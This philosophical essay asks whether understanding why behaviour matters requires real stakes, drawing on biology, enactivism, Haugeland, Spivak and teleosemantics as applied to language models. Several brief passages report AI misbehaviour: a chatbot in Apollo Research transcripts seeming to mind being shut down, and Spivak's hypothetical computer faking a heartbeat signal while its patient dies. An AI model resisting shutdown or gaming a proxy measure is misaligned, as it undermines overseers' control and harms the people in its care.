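# Are real stakes necessary for understanding why behaviour matters?

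## What the claim says and what its words mean

Living things often act in ways that serve them well. Birds leave before the food runs out, and people boil water they suspect is foul. Philosophers and biologists have long asked how much of this behaviour comes with an understanding of what it is for, and where that understanding comes from. One answer is that organisms understand what their behaviour is for because, over a very long past, the ones that got it wrong died. This answer matters for language models, programs that learn from huge quantities of text how to produce more of it. They can say at length why an act would do harm, but nothing in their past looks much like a death. If this answer is right, they are repeating what creatures with something to lose have said.

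An animal avoids a poisonous berry, a person has read that the berry kills, and a program has learned from thousands of written accounts of poisonings. Each is right about the danger in its own way, but it is hard to say which of them understands why eating the berry matters.

### The argument and its two readings

Set out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. A process in which failure meant death shaped organisms.
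2. Because of that process, organisms understand what their behaviour is for.
3. A learner that has never gone through such a process lacks what produced this understanding, or lacks part of what the understanding is.
4. So such a learner does not understand what its behaviour is for, however well it behaves.

The process in the opening premise is natural selection. It leaves organisms with a selection history, meaning a past in which variants that failed died out or left fewer offspring, so that present traits are those that worked. Hardly anyone disputes that organisms have such a history. The next premise assumes more than it seems to. A flatworm's selection history is as long as a human's, yet few people would credit a flatworm with understanding anything, so the argument has to be that a selection history is necessary for understanding, not that it is sufficient.

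The "or" in the third premise joins two different claims. The causal claim is that stakes (good or bad outcomes that an act can bring to the one who acts) are needed to produce understanding. The constitutive claim is that having stakes is part of what understanding is, so nothing without them could count as understanding. Measles gives a rough parallel. People once became immune to measles only by catching it, and someone might have concluded that immunity requires the illness. The vaccine refuted that causal claim. But a vaccine can't make someone a survivor of measles, because having had the disease is part of what being a survivor is.

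An essay in Big Think comes close to the causal claim. Organisms cannot train on millions of data points or draw megawatts of power, and the essay suggests that these "real-world pressures" may drive the ability to abstract causal principles from little experience. This is plausible, but the pressures it lists are shortages of energy, time and experience, and an engineer could impose the same shortages on a program that nothing can harm. The essay adds that causal understanding cannot come from passive observation. But acting need not involve risk, as when a child flicks a light switch to see what happens.

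The constitutive claim draws more on biology. The Transmitter's *Johannes Jaeger explains why we should care* summarises the view of Jaeger, of the Complexity Science Hub in Vienna, that living beings must continually regenerate themselves and judge what is important for going on living, and that artificial intelligence "does not and cannot". The word "cannot" makes this much stronger than a remark about how present systems came about. *The Inversion Thesis*, by the pseudonymous essayist gnowgi, locates the difference in norms. gnowgi argues that some states of an organism are compatible with its continued existence and others are not, and that all later norms rest on this primitive one, whereas a model's outputs are held to objectives that somebody else imposed. gnowgi leaves open whether this bears on understanding, which seems right, because a system might have no norms of its own and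 still grasp what is good or bad for someone else. Showing that it could not would take a further argument.

A single learner that understands why behaviour matters but has no stakes would refute the claim that stakes are causally necessary for understanding, provided that the test of understanding doesn't mention stakes. It would not refute the milder claim that stakes help, which has to be tested by comparing learners that are alike in everything except their stakes. Defenders may also reply that the learner got its understanding from the writings of people who did have something to lose. That may be true, but it would still mean that the learner itself needed no stakes.

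Good performance cannot refute the constitutive claim, because its defenders will call the performance imitation, so the claim has to be tested against cases and arguments. A vet understands why it matters that a dog has eaten chocolate, even though the chocolate would not harm the vet. A defender can fairly answer that the vet is mortal and knows from other occasions what harm is, but this changes the requirement from having a stake in this outcome to having a stake in something. It is also unclear what the requirement explains. Suppose two advisers explain the danger equally well and handle new cases equally well, but only one of them could die. Someone who says that the other adviser does not understand ought to be able to name a difference between them other than the stake that the definition requires.

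### Five things that people call stakes

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "stakes". The argument starts with the deaths of ancestors, which are all in the past. An animal that avoids a poisonous berry has not died from eating it, and may never have seen anything die that way. It inherited its genome from ancestors that happened to leave the berry alone.

The learner's own possible destruction lies in the present and the future. A system is precarious when it will cease to exist unless it keeps acting to maintain itself. A laptop can burn, but it is not precarious, because it does nothing to keep itself going. Talking about its own end does not make a system precarious either. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) revisits transcripts from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, in which a chatbot seemed to mind that its operators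 were shutting it down. The researchers had instructed it to advance renewable energy at all costs, then given it a company email saying it would be shut down because the company no longer shared that aim. The shutdown would have prevented the chatbot from pursuing its assigned goal, but the transcripts do not establish whether it would also have been a loss to the chatbot.

Feeling pain or pleasure is different from having one's survival at stake, though the two often go together. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio treats feelings as signals of success or failure at staying alive, an idea that *Only what is alive can be conscious* takes up. But feelings don't always match what helps or harms survival. Carbon monoxide can kill a sleeper who feels nothing, and saccharin tastes pleasant but provides no nourishment.

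Training pressure is the adjustment of a learner's parameters by an error or reward signal, whether or not anything is good or bad for the learner. It resembles selection, since both keep what works, but the resemblance may not go deep. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, points out that natural selection has to work through a small genome, which then builds an entire brain, while gradient descent, the usual way of training a network, adjusts every parameter directly. It gives friendship as an example. Looking friendly helped our ancestors survive, and it is simpler for genes to build a real friend than to spell out a complete guide to faking it. Gradient descent has less need of the simpler solution. This is a suspicion rather than a finding, but if it is right, two learners under pressure to behave the same way can end up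 very different inside.

Some people count the results of training as stakes. Stephen Downes, who writes about learning, reports an argument that language models have something at stake, regardless of what, if anything, they feel, because their behaviour is, in the words of a writer named Temte, "functionally organised around protecting something". As a definition, this is too broad. A burglar alarm is organised around protecting something, but a burglary is bad for the people in the house, not for the alarm. A program that advises hikers about berries is similar in at least one respect. A wrong answer may kill the hiker, but it does not follow that anything is good or bad for the program.

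That leaves consequences the learner has only heard or read about. Here "stakes" refers more to how the learner finds out about a consequence than to a kind of loss. A person who reads that the berry kills learns secondhand about a danger they really face, while the program has the report but apparently faces no danger itself.

An argument that begins with dead ancestors and ends with a program that has "nothing to lose" has switched from past stakes to present ones. The two are different, since a robot that must keep its battery charged or stop functioning would have something like a present stake but no ancestors.

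### Predicting, understanding and being moved

A learner needs only a model of consequences to predict that the berry will kill. Such a model is an internal state that lets the learner predict what would follow from acts it has not yet performed. To understand why an act matters, the learner must also grasp what makes the outcome good or bad, well enough to explain the reason and apply it to new cases. Here, a learner is "moved" when the fact that an outcome is good or bad changes what it chooses.

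Dishaw (2024), in *The Object of Moral Understanding*, describes two people who can explain something without seeing how it bears on what they should do. A selfish nutritionist can explain in great detail how undercooked chicken made his partner ill, but does not see her illness as a reason to look after her. A hedge fund manager plans to buy the rights to a medicine and raise its price. He knows that this would be wrong because he could not justify it to the people who need the drug, but he thinks "So what?" and goes ahead. Dishaw argues that the manager has failed to understand how the wrongness of the act bears on what he should do, and does not merely lack concern. Dishaw compares him with a second manager, who concludes that he should not raise the price but does it anyway out of weakness. On this view, the second manager's failing is purely one of motivation, whereas the first also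 fails to understand something because he never draws that conclusion.

If this is right, someone can explain why an outcome is bad without seeing it as a reason, and can see it as a reason without acting on it. The reverse can also happen. *The Phenomenal Appreciation of Reasons* discusses Huckleberry Finn, who believes he has decisive moral reason not to help the runaway slave Jim, but helps him escape anyway. Huck seems to respond to something his stated beliefs get wrong.

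Not everyone accepts that understanding and being moved are separate. *The Role of Affect in Moral Grasp and Understanding* gives feeling a role in grasping moral truths. According to the paper, Howard (2018) goes further in *Sentimentalism about Moral Understanding* and makes a state such as desire part of moral understanding itself. These views are the closest in epistemology to the constitutive claim, but they fall some way short of it because a desire need not concern one's own fate. For example, people want things for their grandchildren that they will not live to see.

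### Knowing why and understanding why

Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge, have their own literature on understanding why something is so. *Understanding* (2021), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the contrast this literature starts from. A person can gain a piece of knowledge in isolation, just by looking or asking, but understanding is harder to get and consists in seeing how things connect.

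Most other accounts respond to the one Alison Hills gives in *Understanding Why* (2015). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* lists six abilities that her account requires. Suppose *p* is "it is bad to eat this berry" and *q* is the reason, "it would kill you". To understand why *p*, a person must be able to follow someone else's explanation of why *p*, explain it in their own words, draw the conclusion *p* from *q*, and give *q* when told only *p*. They must also be able to do the last two for a similar pair, *p′* and *q′*, such as "it is bad to eat this mushroom" and "it would destroy your liver". The abilities come in degrees.

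Hills gives an example of someone who knows why something is wrong but lacks the abilities that understanding requires. Mary, who has thought hard about vegetarianism, tells Eleanor that eating meat is wrong because modern farming is cruel. Eleanor believes her, and so knows on trust why it is wrong, but she can't work out whether it is also wrong to eat fish, or animals reared in better conditions.

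Sliwa, in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* (2017), replies that Eleanor cannot say what follows for fish just because she doesn't know how farms keep and slaughter their animals. Sliwa holds that understanding why an act is right or wrong means knowing enough about why, and that how much is enough depends on the context. Sliwa also doubts that understanding requires the ability to explain. Julie, an invented character, always does the right thing because she responds to the features that make it right, but she shrugs when pressed for a reason.

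Other accounts divide along similar lines. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stephen Grimm takes understanding to be a grasp of what depends on what, which lets a person anticipate how changing one thing would change others. Kareem Khalifa thinks any abilities this involves are the ordinary ones scientists use to test explanations. Smith (2014), in *Explanation, understanding, and control*, ties understanding to action by requiring that a person be able to form rational intentions from the explanation across a range of conditions.

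None of these accounts lists having something to lose as a condition. On some of them, though, it matters where an understanding came from. Jonathan Kvanvig imagines a reader whose dyslexia miraculously turns an error-filled history book into truths, and holds that this reader could come to understand the subject. Duncan Pritchard objects that a grasp has to come from a reliable source. He requires only reliability, and a source can be reliable without being dangerous, so his objection does not by itself support the argument from selection.

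Cases of first-hand experience support the argument better. Sliwa quotes George Orwell's account of a hanging in Burma, where the condemned man stepped aside to avoid a puddle and Orwell saw for the first time what it means to destroy a healthy, conscious man. Orwell seems to have understood something there that he had not learned from reasoning, but he was in no danger himself. Sliwa's other examples involve people who had something to lose, such as a woman who has worked in a hostile office and now notices harassment that others miss. Together, these examples suggest that being present can teach what argument does not, but they leave it unclear how much the risk adds.

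### What each of the three has

If the animal avoids the berry because of an inborn dislike of red, it may predict nothing. If it once ate a little and fell ill, it may expect to feel sick, and then an outcome that is bad for it does change what it chooses. In the inborn case, the poison explains why the dislike spread among the animal's ancestors, but the animal today is reacting to a colour. It has none of the abilities to explain that Hills describes. Whether it could still understand without words, as Julie does, depends on what it responds to. An animal that shuns the red berry but eats the same poison in a white one is not responding to what makes the berry bad.

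Someone who has read only that a berry kills predicts the death and ordinarily keeps away. What they understand depends on which "why" is in question. They have no idea how the berry kills and could not say which other berries do. But they need little instruction to understand why dying would be bad. From the warning alone, they can work out that they should keep the berry away from children and hurry to a hospital if someone has swallowed one. Boyd's *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* calls testimony cooperative when it relies significantly on the hearer's own background, and this looks like a clear case. Because readers of the warning already have mortal bodies, dead ancestors and some experience of pain, their success does not show that words would be enough for a learner with none of these.

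The program is such a learner, or the nearest thing to one. It predicts well, but whether it understands depends on the account of understanding. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) credits current models with substantial functional understanding in bounded domains because they generalise systematically and reason in multiple steps, abilities close to what Hills asks for. It also says that they lack the body and the stable internal state that a human-like, experiential understanding would need. Among the sceptics in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), Yildirim and Paul allow the models only "instrumental knowledge", statistical connections that yield useful predictions, and Goddu and colleagues deny them genuine understanding altogether. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) remarks that a machine may understand on one account and fail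 to on another, such as one that requires a satisfactory internal model of the world. Better data about the program will not resolve that kind of disagreement; as Millière (2026) argues, disputes over these systems stem from deep disagreements about language and cognition.

It is harder still to tell whether anything moves the program. The poison certainly changes its output, since the program warns the hiker. It might give the warning because the hiker's death would be bad, or only because training rewarded warnings. Both explanations predict the same warning, so telling them apart would require cases where the response that training rewarded differs from the one that would prevent harm.

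## The view that only a being with something to lose can understand what matters

Two groups of philosophers have worked out the constitutive claim in detail. One group starts from the biology of single cells and holds that a living body has to be at risk. The other starts from what it takes to follow a story or stand by a scientific result, and holds that a commitment tied to a person's sense of who they are has to be at risk. Both groups owe a good deal to Martin Heidegger, the German philosopher who described human existence as care (*Sorge*), and they are easy to confuse.

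### Metabolism and need

Hans Jonas, a student of Heidegger's who later turned to the philosophy of biology, began with metabolism. Unlike a stone, which lasts by remaining the same lump of matter, an organism lasts only by replacing the matter it constantly loses. This gives it a kind of freedom, because it doesn't depend on any particular atoms, but also a permanent need for new matter.

Weber and Varela (2002), in *Life after Kant*, quote Jonas at length and build on him. They argue, roughly, that an organism keeps its form while exchanging its matter, and perishes if the exchange stops, so it has to act to stay alive. On their account, this makes it concerned about its own existence, so even the simplest living thing has a point of view from which some things are good and others bad. Jonas concluded from this that mortality may be the "narrow door" through which value entered an otherwise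 indifferent universe.

A candle flame poses a problem for the argument. Matter streams through a flame too, and it keeps its shape until the wax runs out, but nobody thinks that going out is bad for the flame. Weber and Varela distinguish organisms from flames by autopoiesis, or self-production, a concept Varela developed with Humberto Maturana in Santiago in the early 1970s. A cell's chemistry makes the membrane that holds the chemistry together, so the cell constantly produces the parts that produce it, whereas a flame makes neither its wax nor its wick. Weber and Varela connect this with Kant, who defined a natural purpose as something that is both cause and effect of itself. Kant thought people cannot help seeing organisms as purposive but never settled whether organisms really are, while Weber and Varela say that they are.

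This view depends on the step from need to concern. A cell will fall apart unless it does certain things, and the view has to explain why those things would also matter to the cell. Weber and Varela offer two kinds of support. The first is the theory of self-production, which is meant to explain how there can be an individual with an interest in itself. The second is human experience. People know from the inside what it is to want to go on living, and they can recognise the same striving in a bacterium that swims away from a noxious chemical. As Jonas put it, "life can only be known by life". Critics have mostly criticised this second kind of support, which, unlike the first, is not theoretical biology.

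### A bacterium swimming towards sugar

Varela's example was a bacterium in water that contains more sucrose in one direction than in the other. The bacterium breaks down sucrose and uses the energy to rebuild its membrane and replace worn-out enzymes, including the ones that break down sucrose. Sucrose is food only in relation to an organism that can use it this way, and water without sucrose is bad only in relation to an organism that needs it. Weber and Varela call the physical surroundings the organism's environment, and what those surroundings mean for the organism its world.

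In *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* (2005), Ezequiel Di Paolo, who works in the same tradition, argued that self-production alone supplies only an all-or-nothing norm. Suppose a cell dies when its energy store falls below 10 units. A cell with 90 units and a cell with 11 are both producing themselves, so by that standard they are doing equally well, and nothing is wrong with the second until it dies. The theory therefore cannot account for hunger, danger or things getting worse.

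Di Paolo therefore added adaptivity, a system's capacity to regulate itself with respect to the limits within which it can survive. When an adaptive system gets close to such a limit, it distinguishes drifting towards the limit from drifting away from it, and acts to turn the first into the second. In the example, it now matters whether the energy store is rising or falling as well as whether it is above 10. An adaptive cell whose store is at 15 and falling acts to reverse the fall before the store reaches 10.

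This explains the swimming, which was somewhat puzzling on the earlier account. *Escherichia coli*, the best-studied swimmer, moves in straight runs of about a second, broken by tumbles that turn it in a random direction. It is too small to learn much by comparing the sugar at its two ends, so it compares the concentration now with the concentration a few seconds ago, and tumbles less often if the level has risen. Runs up the gradient therefore last longer than runs down it, and the cell drifts towards the sugar, responding to a decline well before it starves.

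But the bacterium may not be responding to a decline in its own condition. In the 1960s the biochemist Julius Adler found that *E. coli* swims towards some sugars it cannot use, and that mutants unable to break down galactose still swim towards it. In those cases the cell responds because its receptors detect the molecule, whether or not it can metabolise it. Some bacterial swimming does depend on the cell's energy supply. A cell moving up a gradient could therefore be regulating its own state, or it could be responding through a receptor that was useful to its ancestors. Only the first fits Di Paolo's definition. The second is much more like the animal with an inborn dislike of red berries. This doesn't refute adaptivity, which doesn't require every response to be adaptive, but it does make the swimming bacterium a weaker example of it.

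### What is good for a cell and what a cell understands

Even if sugar is good for the bacterium and the bacterium is regulating itself, it doesn't understand that sugar is good for it. Adler's mutants were attracted to galactose even though they couldn't use it. A bacterium can't follow an explanation or apply a reason to a new case.

Defenders can accept most of this. Weber and Varela speak of value in the cell as prefiguring what comes later, which is a much weaker claim than that the cell understands anything. Their view is probably best read as the claim that things must be good or bad *for* a being before that being can grasp that anything is good or bad. But self-production explains, at most, how a cell comes to have a good of its own. As with gnowgi's norms, a further argument is needed to show that only a being with a good of its own can grasp what is good for others.

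Jonas's remark that only life can know life would fill this gap if it were true. He thought that a purely mathematical intellect, even a divine one, would look at an organism and see particles coming and going, but miss that it was trying to stay alive. Di Paolo's improvement makes this harder to believe, because it defines adaptivity in terms of states, limits and directions of drift. Anything able to measure the cell's energy store could work out that falling sugar is bad for the cell, and that a drug that blocks its sugar uptake would be bad for it in much the same way, even if the measurer had never struggled to stay alive. As biologists define an organism's good more exactly, being an organism seems less necessary for recognising it. A defender can answer that the measurer knows that the cell is heading for a limit but not that this is *bad*. That is a fair answer, but it relies entirely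 on concern, which the theory of self-production was supposed to explain.

Villalobos and Ward (2016), in *Lived Experience and Cognitive Science*, argue that Jonas projects the structure of human experience onto cells when he credits every organism with the beginnings of concern for its own preservation and of desire for what does it good. They add that Jonas himself understood his project to rest on an anthropomorphic assumption. This is a problem for enactivism, the school of cognitive science that Varela helped to found, which treats cognition as something an organism does in the course of keeping itself going. Enactivists want a new framework for a science of the mind, but science doesn't allow unexplained purposes in nature. Villalobos and Ward think that enactivists must either stop inferring the experience of all organisms from human experience or describe a kind of science that can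 tolerate that inference. As an example of the first option, they offer Maturana's version of the theory, which they think avoids the problem.

Several commentators replied. *Modern Anthropomorphism and Phenomenological Method* suggests that a "modern" anthropomorphism is, at least on the face of it, compatible with today's varied life sciences. *Sweeping Anthropomorphism Under the MAT* points out that the word "anthropomorphism" is ambiguous in a way that leaves Villalobos and Ward's own position open to the charge. Even if it does, that doesn't help Jonas, since both positions could be anthropomorphic. *Phenomenological Teleology and Human Interactivity* offers a more useful reply, that enactivists do try to give their talk of purposes a rigorous scientific justification and, if anything, pay too little attention to human experience. Adaptivity seems to be an example of such a justification,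 but it only justifies saying that a cell regulates itself. Weber and Varela put the word "desire" in inverted commas when they apply it to living things in general, and nothing in Di Paolo's definition of adaptivity would justify removing them.

If bacteria feel nothing, it could still be true that only precarious beings understand anything, but a sceptic about language models would lose the main reason for believing it, which was that concern arises out of need. If a cell can be in need without being concerned, then concern requires something besides need, and it is an open question whether it requires need at all.

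### Reasons that have little to do with staying alive

People go on hunger strike, give kidneys to strangers, and spend the last months of an illness finishing a book they won't see published. If what matters to a being is whatever keeps it alive, all these people are making a mistake. It is also hard to derive smaller things from survival, such as why someone shouldn't read their sister's diary.

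Jonas anticipated this objection. If permanence were the point, he wrote, life should not have started in the first place, and the question to ask is "duration of what?" On this reply, an organism maintains a particular way of living, which in an animal with a brain includes much more than metabolism. Weber and Varela say only that a many-celled animal owes its individuality to its nervous system. Di Paolo and other enactivists have since gone further by treating habits roughly as Varela treated cells. A habit of going to church on Sundays lasts only as long as somebody keeps going, and each visit makes the next a little more likely. So a habit is precarious too, and events can be good or bad for the person who has it without affecting their health. The hunger striker is maintaining one identity to the detriment of another.

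This reply is reasonable, but it changes what is at risk from an organism to a pattern of activity that has to keep renewing itself. Friendships and chess clubs are also patterns of this sort. Enactivists will say that such patterns must depend on living bodies, and in every familiar case they do. But the argument from metabolism to concern relied on what happens to an organism when its chemistry stops, and it isn't clear how much of that argument applies to chess clubs.

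Birhane and McGann (2024), in *Large Models of What?*, use the wider notion of precariousness to argue against the idea that language models are linguistic agents. They argue that language is something people do together, not a finished thing that enough data could capture, and that doing it requires a body, participation and precariousness, all of which the models lack. People who talk to each other can fall out, lose face or come away changed, while the model has nothing at stake. One of their examples is algospeak, the coded vocabulary people use to try to get posts past automated moderation, such as "unalive" for "kill". People who use it risk losing their accounts, and sometimes their income.

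Some of Birhane and McGann's claims about how models behave are out of date, but their argument about precariousness does not depend on them. That argument supports a conclusion about agency. A model that helps someone word such a post is not a party to the exchange in the way the person is. Whether something can understand an exchange without being a party to it is a different question. A historian reading the letters of censored prisoners a century later, when nothing depends on them any more, can see why the prisoners wrote about bad weather when they meant hunger. Birhane and McGann could reply that the historian has had something at stake in many other conversations, but that weakens the requirement, as it did with the vet. They also limit their claims to present kinds of model, and allow that engineers might one day build artificial linguistic agents.

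### Computers that don't give a damn

In 1979, when the most impressive language programs could discuss little more than toy blocks, the American philosopher John Haugeland wrote that the trouble with artificial intelligence was that "computers don't give a damn". His essay, *Understanding Natural Language*, bases its case on what it takes to read rather than on metabolism.

He thought that making sense of a text means placing it in some larger whole, and he described four ways of doing so. The first is the way a chess move makes sense, given the rules and the moves before it. The second draws on common sense. In the sentence "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet", readers know that "it" means the raincoat because they know which of the two a person would put somewhere to dry. The third draws on the situation as a whole, as when a reader of a detective story guesses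 where the plot is going. Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI*, a set of notes on the essay, illustrates this with a fable. Khoja sees the moon at the bottom of a well and tries to pull it out with a hook. The hook snags on a rock, then breaks loose, and he falls on his back. He sees the moon in the sky and is proud of having put it back. The story never mentions a reflection, so the reader has to infer it.

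The fourth whole is the reader's own life. Haugeland held that only a being "that cares about who it is" can care about guilt or folly, achievement or self-respect, and that only such a being can read. The fable of the moon may illustrate his point, though he does not use it for this purpose. The joke is that Khoja takes credit for something he did not do, and perhaps only a creature that could make a fool of itself can get it. As the Lancaster notes put it, a computer has no sense of self and so no sense that an experience could diminish or enlarge it.

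The argument moves quickly from grasping folly to being able to care about it. But someone who has never been sexually jealous can follow *Othello*. Haugeland could say that such a reader has minded related things, like being lied to or losing a friend, and draws on those experiences to understand jealousy. That seems right about human readers, but it is a conjecture about how they come to understand, so it supports at most the causal claim.

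In *Haugeland's understanding*, Lemelin (2025) defends Haugeland's view even though programs can now do most of what Haugeland thought they couldn't. ChatGPT interprets the raincoat sentence correctly and gives a sensible reason. The researchers behind the Winograd Schema Challenge, a well-known test made of similar sentences, have conceded that language models have beaten it. Lemelin accepts all this and sees no sign of a principled limit on what the models can output.

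Lemelin rejects as "additive" the natural inference that the models now have three of Haugeland's four ingredients and lack only the last. On Lemelin's alternative, the "transformative" view, caring changes what the other capacities are, so a model and a person who parse the same sentence are not exercising the same capacity. Lemelin also denies that human and machine understanding are like the flight of birds and aeroplanes, the same thing done in different ways, though many people would say they are.

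The reason comes from Haugeland's later writing on Heidegger. A biologist who studies cell division has to let the cells prove her wrong, which means following up results that don't replicate and not bending her observations to fit. Occasionally she may have to consider that the framework of her whole field is mistaken. Haugeland calls this taking responsibility, and he thinks it is possible only for someone with a great deal at stake, because if her specialty dies she no longer knows who she is professionally. He borrows the term "death" from Heidegger, and Lemelin explains that it refers here to the collapse of a way of making sense of things, not to biological death. On this account, a being without care cannot tell what makes sense from what doesn't, so for a language model, cells are not things it could be right or wrong about.

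Understanding cells plausibly requires being open to correction by how they behave, but it is doubtful that being open to correction requires minding about it. A program that discards its model of cell division when the predictions fail is open to correction whether or not it minds, and Lemelin needs to explain what it would get wrong by not minding. Lemelin does say that language models show a "demonstrated indifference" to the stakes of what they say, citing a news report of a lawsuit in which a mother says that a chatbot led her son to kill himself. But if conduct can demonstrate indifference, then a model that reliably acted with care should count against the thesis, which is hard to reconcile with Lemelin's claim that output doesn't settle the matter.

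A quicker way to challenge Haugeland is to look for people who can say what is at stake for them and why, but who no longer seem to care. Neurologists have described patients rather like this. Haugeland could reply that these patients once cared, but he would then be saying that past caring is enough.

### The heartbeat generator

In *Who cares about a computation?*, the mathematician David Spivak (2026) reaches a similar view through the history of computing. The first computers were people, often women, who did long calculations by hand. Alan Turing analysed what they did with pencil and paper (read a symbol, change it, move along, keep track of the place) and described a machine that could do it too. He left out why they did the work. Some cared about the mission, and others about their families or mathematics. Turing didn't need this for his purposes, and Spivak objects only that there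 is still no theory of it.

Spivak provisionally defines caring about something as seeing a possibility for it and staying faithful to that possibility beyond any particular model, measurement or goal. In the essay's example, someone puts a computer in charge of a patient and tells it that success means detecting a heartbeat. The computer might install a device that makes the sound of a heartbeat, and the patient might die while the sound continues. A person who cared would realise that the measurement no longer tracked the patient's life, and would run to check on the patient. Spivak's point is that no list of objectives, however well written, would cover everything a carer is answerable to.

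The example is a good one, but it can be read in two ways. The computer may not know that a recorded heartbeat is compatible with death, in which case it fails to predict. Or it may know this, and be able to explain it to anybody who asked, but not care. In that case it may understand without being moved. The essay seems to be about the second case, which doesn't support the idea that a thing with nothing to lose cannot understand. Having a mortal body doesn't prevent this failure either. When the English health service set a four-hour limit on waiting in emergency departments, some hospitals left patients outside in ambulances so that the clock would not start. The people responsible had everything that evolution could give them, but at that moment they cared about meeting the time limit.

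Spivak gives an unusually clear account of where caring comes from and how past stakes could produce felt ones. A person who neglects a friend in trouble, or work that needs doing, feels bad and can usually stop the feeling only by changing something in the world. Spivak thinks evolution made such feelings hard to override because organisms whose signals were wrong, or easy to switch off, did not last. Spivak describes the body as "an active record of who died and who thrived", much as the internet is a record of what people have written.

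This explains how organisms came to care. It doesn't show that caring can arise only in this way, and Spivak doesn't claim that. Spivak predicts that somebody will build machines that care, or "careputers", and imagines an AI that looks after the servers it runs on and would lose all its weights (the numbers fixed by training) if it failed. Monitoring the servers' health would not be enough. The AI would have to want the servers to be all right, so that their decay bothered it, and fixing them would have to be the easiest way to stop being bothered. A smoke alarm fails the last condition, because taking out the battery can be easier than clearing the smoke. Hunger comes closer to meeting it. Spivak admits to not knowing how to specify the wanting, and suspects that this is the real difficulty.

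Spivak also reports that language models in 2026 do poor work unless someone keeps pushing them, and takes this as a sign that they don't care. This is weak evidence, even if others have found the same. The essay grants that computers can already pursue a goal persistently when someone gives them one, so persistence is different from caring, and even a model that never dropped a task would not have shown that it cared.

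### A body or a commitment

Jonas thinks need comes before caring. A cell has something to lose whether or not it cares, and if it does care, that is because of what it could lose. Haugeland and Spivak are closer to the opposite view, that caring creates the possibility of loss. When a stamp burns, its collector loses something because she cared about it, though her neighbour saw only a scrap of paper. On this view, no one can show that a program doesn't care by pointing out that it has nothing to lose. That claim already assumes the program doesn't care, which someone would have to show on other grounds.

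The two versions also differ on which machines could understand what matters. A machine might make its own replacement parts, search for fuel and break down permanently if it found none, yet have no conception of itself as anybody. Jonas's argument seems to apply to this machine, but Haugeland's does not. A program with no real body might work for years within one theory of cell division, come to think of itself as the theory's defender, and finally give the theory up because the evidence is against it. Haugeland's model of responsibility is a scientist who does just that, but by Jonas's standard the program has no needs. A defender of either version therefore has to think that the other picks the wrong condition, and describing both conditions as having "something to lose" hides this disagreement.

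One could try to connect commitment with mortality by arguing that commitments weigh on people because life is short. Someone who gives ten years to a theory can't get them back. This argument has some merit, but an immortal could still be ashamed of a shoddy experiment, and shame is closer to what Haugeland was talking about.

Weber and Varela set the hardest test for a real machine, which is that it must produce itself. A robot that recharges itself fails because somebody else made its battery and motors, but an artificial cell might pass. Adaptivity alone is easier to build, and researchers have made simple agents that must keep an internal quantity within limits or stop. Haugeland wrote that machines lack personality "at present", and Birhane and McGann similarly do not rule out future machines. These positions are more cautious than Jaeger's unqualified "cannot".

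Spivak's example of an AI that tends its own servers can be used to test whether understanding what matters requires having something to lose now. Suppose the AI has a backup in another building and can explain why a fire in the server room would be a disaster, and for whom. An engineer then deletes the backup, so the AI has something to lose. Nothing inside the AI has changed, so it would be very odd if it only then began to understand why fires matter. A defender will reply that a risk added afterwards is not enough, and that the AI's whole make-up would have to come from a process in which such risks had counted. Spivak says something close to this about the AI in the example. But then understanding would depend on the history that formed the system rather than on what it stands to lose today.

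## The view that a history of selection or training is enough

If understanding depends on the history that formed a system, it matters which kinds of history count. Many philosophers of biology think natural selection is only one kind that does. Their theory, teleosemantics, explains what a mental state is about by what earlier states of the same kind did. *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)* (1998), an entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls such theories controversial because they make an organism's past affect the content of its present states.

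Teleosemantics is a theory of representation, and representing something falls well short of understanding it. But understanding why fire is dangerous requires some state that is about fire. If a history of selection or training can supply that state without any present stakes, the constitutive claim loses some of its appeal.

### Hearts and frogs

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Animals have hearts today because earlier hearts pumped blood, and the noise played no part in that. On the usual account, the function of a part is whatever earlier parts of its kind did that explains why such parts still exist, so the heart's function is to pump blood. A heart that has stopped still has that function, which is why stopping counts as a failure.

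Teleosemantics extends this account to states inside the head. Some cells in a frog's eye fire when a small dark thing moves past, and the firing makes the tongue strike. In the past the small dark thing was often enough a fly, and frogs that ate well left more offspring. Frogs still have these cells because the firing tended to coincide with flies, so the cells' function is to fire when a fly is there. If someone tosses a lead pellet and the frog swallows it, the cells have fired in error. The theory's main attraction is that it allows for error. If a state meant whatever caused it, the frog could never be wrong, because the firing would mean "fly or pellet or passing shadow".

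Hearts have a function but represent nothing, so representation requires more than a function. Ruth Millikan, who worked out one of the first versions of the theory, adds that a representation needs a producer and a consumer. David Papineau's *Teleosemantics* (2016) illustrates this with a monkey's alarm call, where one monkey produces the call and the monkeys that respond are its consumers. The consumers' behaviour determines what the call is about. If they run up a tree, which helps against leopards but not against eagles, the call is about leopards, whatever noise or shadow prompted it.

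In the frog, the consumers are the systems that catch and digest the prey. Those systems needed food, so Millikan takes the firing to be about frog food. Karen Neander, another teleosemanticist, thought it was about something small, dark and moving, because that is what the cells respond to. Daniel Dennett points out in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (1988) that on a reading like Neander's, the eye reports the pellet correctly and the mistake happens later in the brain.

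On Millikan's reading, the content of the frog's state includes what made snapping worthwhile, but it doesn't follow that the frog has any grasp of what snapping is for. Nutrition explains why frogs have the cells, yet nothing in the frog needs to connect flies with nutrition.

### A lineage or a lifetime

Millikan starts from selection over generations, but she allows that learning can confer functions too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes the usual view similarly, saying that a thing's function is what natural selection "or some other similar process" selected it for. Fred Dretske was stricter and thought that a state could be a belief only if it had acquired its role through learning during the animal's life.

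Dretske wanted the meaning of a state to help explain why an individual animal acts as it does, and he concluded that there are no innate beliefs or concepts. The blue jay shows why someone might think this. A jay that has never met a monarch butterfly will eat one, and the poison makes it vomit. Afterwards it avoids orange and black wings because, in its own experience, they went with illness. An inborn dislike of red berries, by contrast, exists because red went with poison in the lives of other animals.

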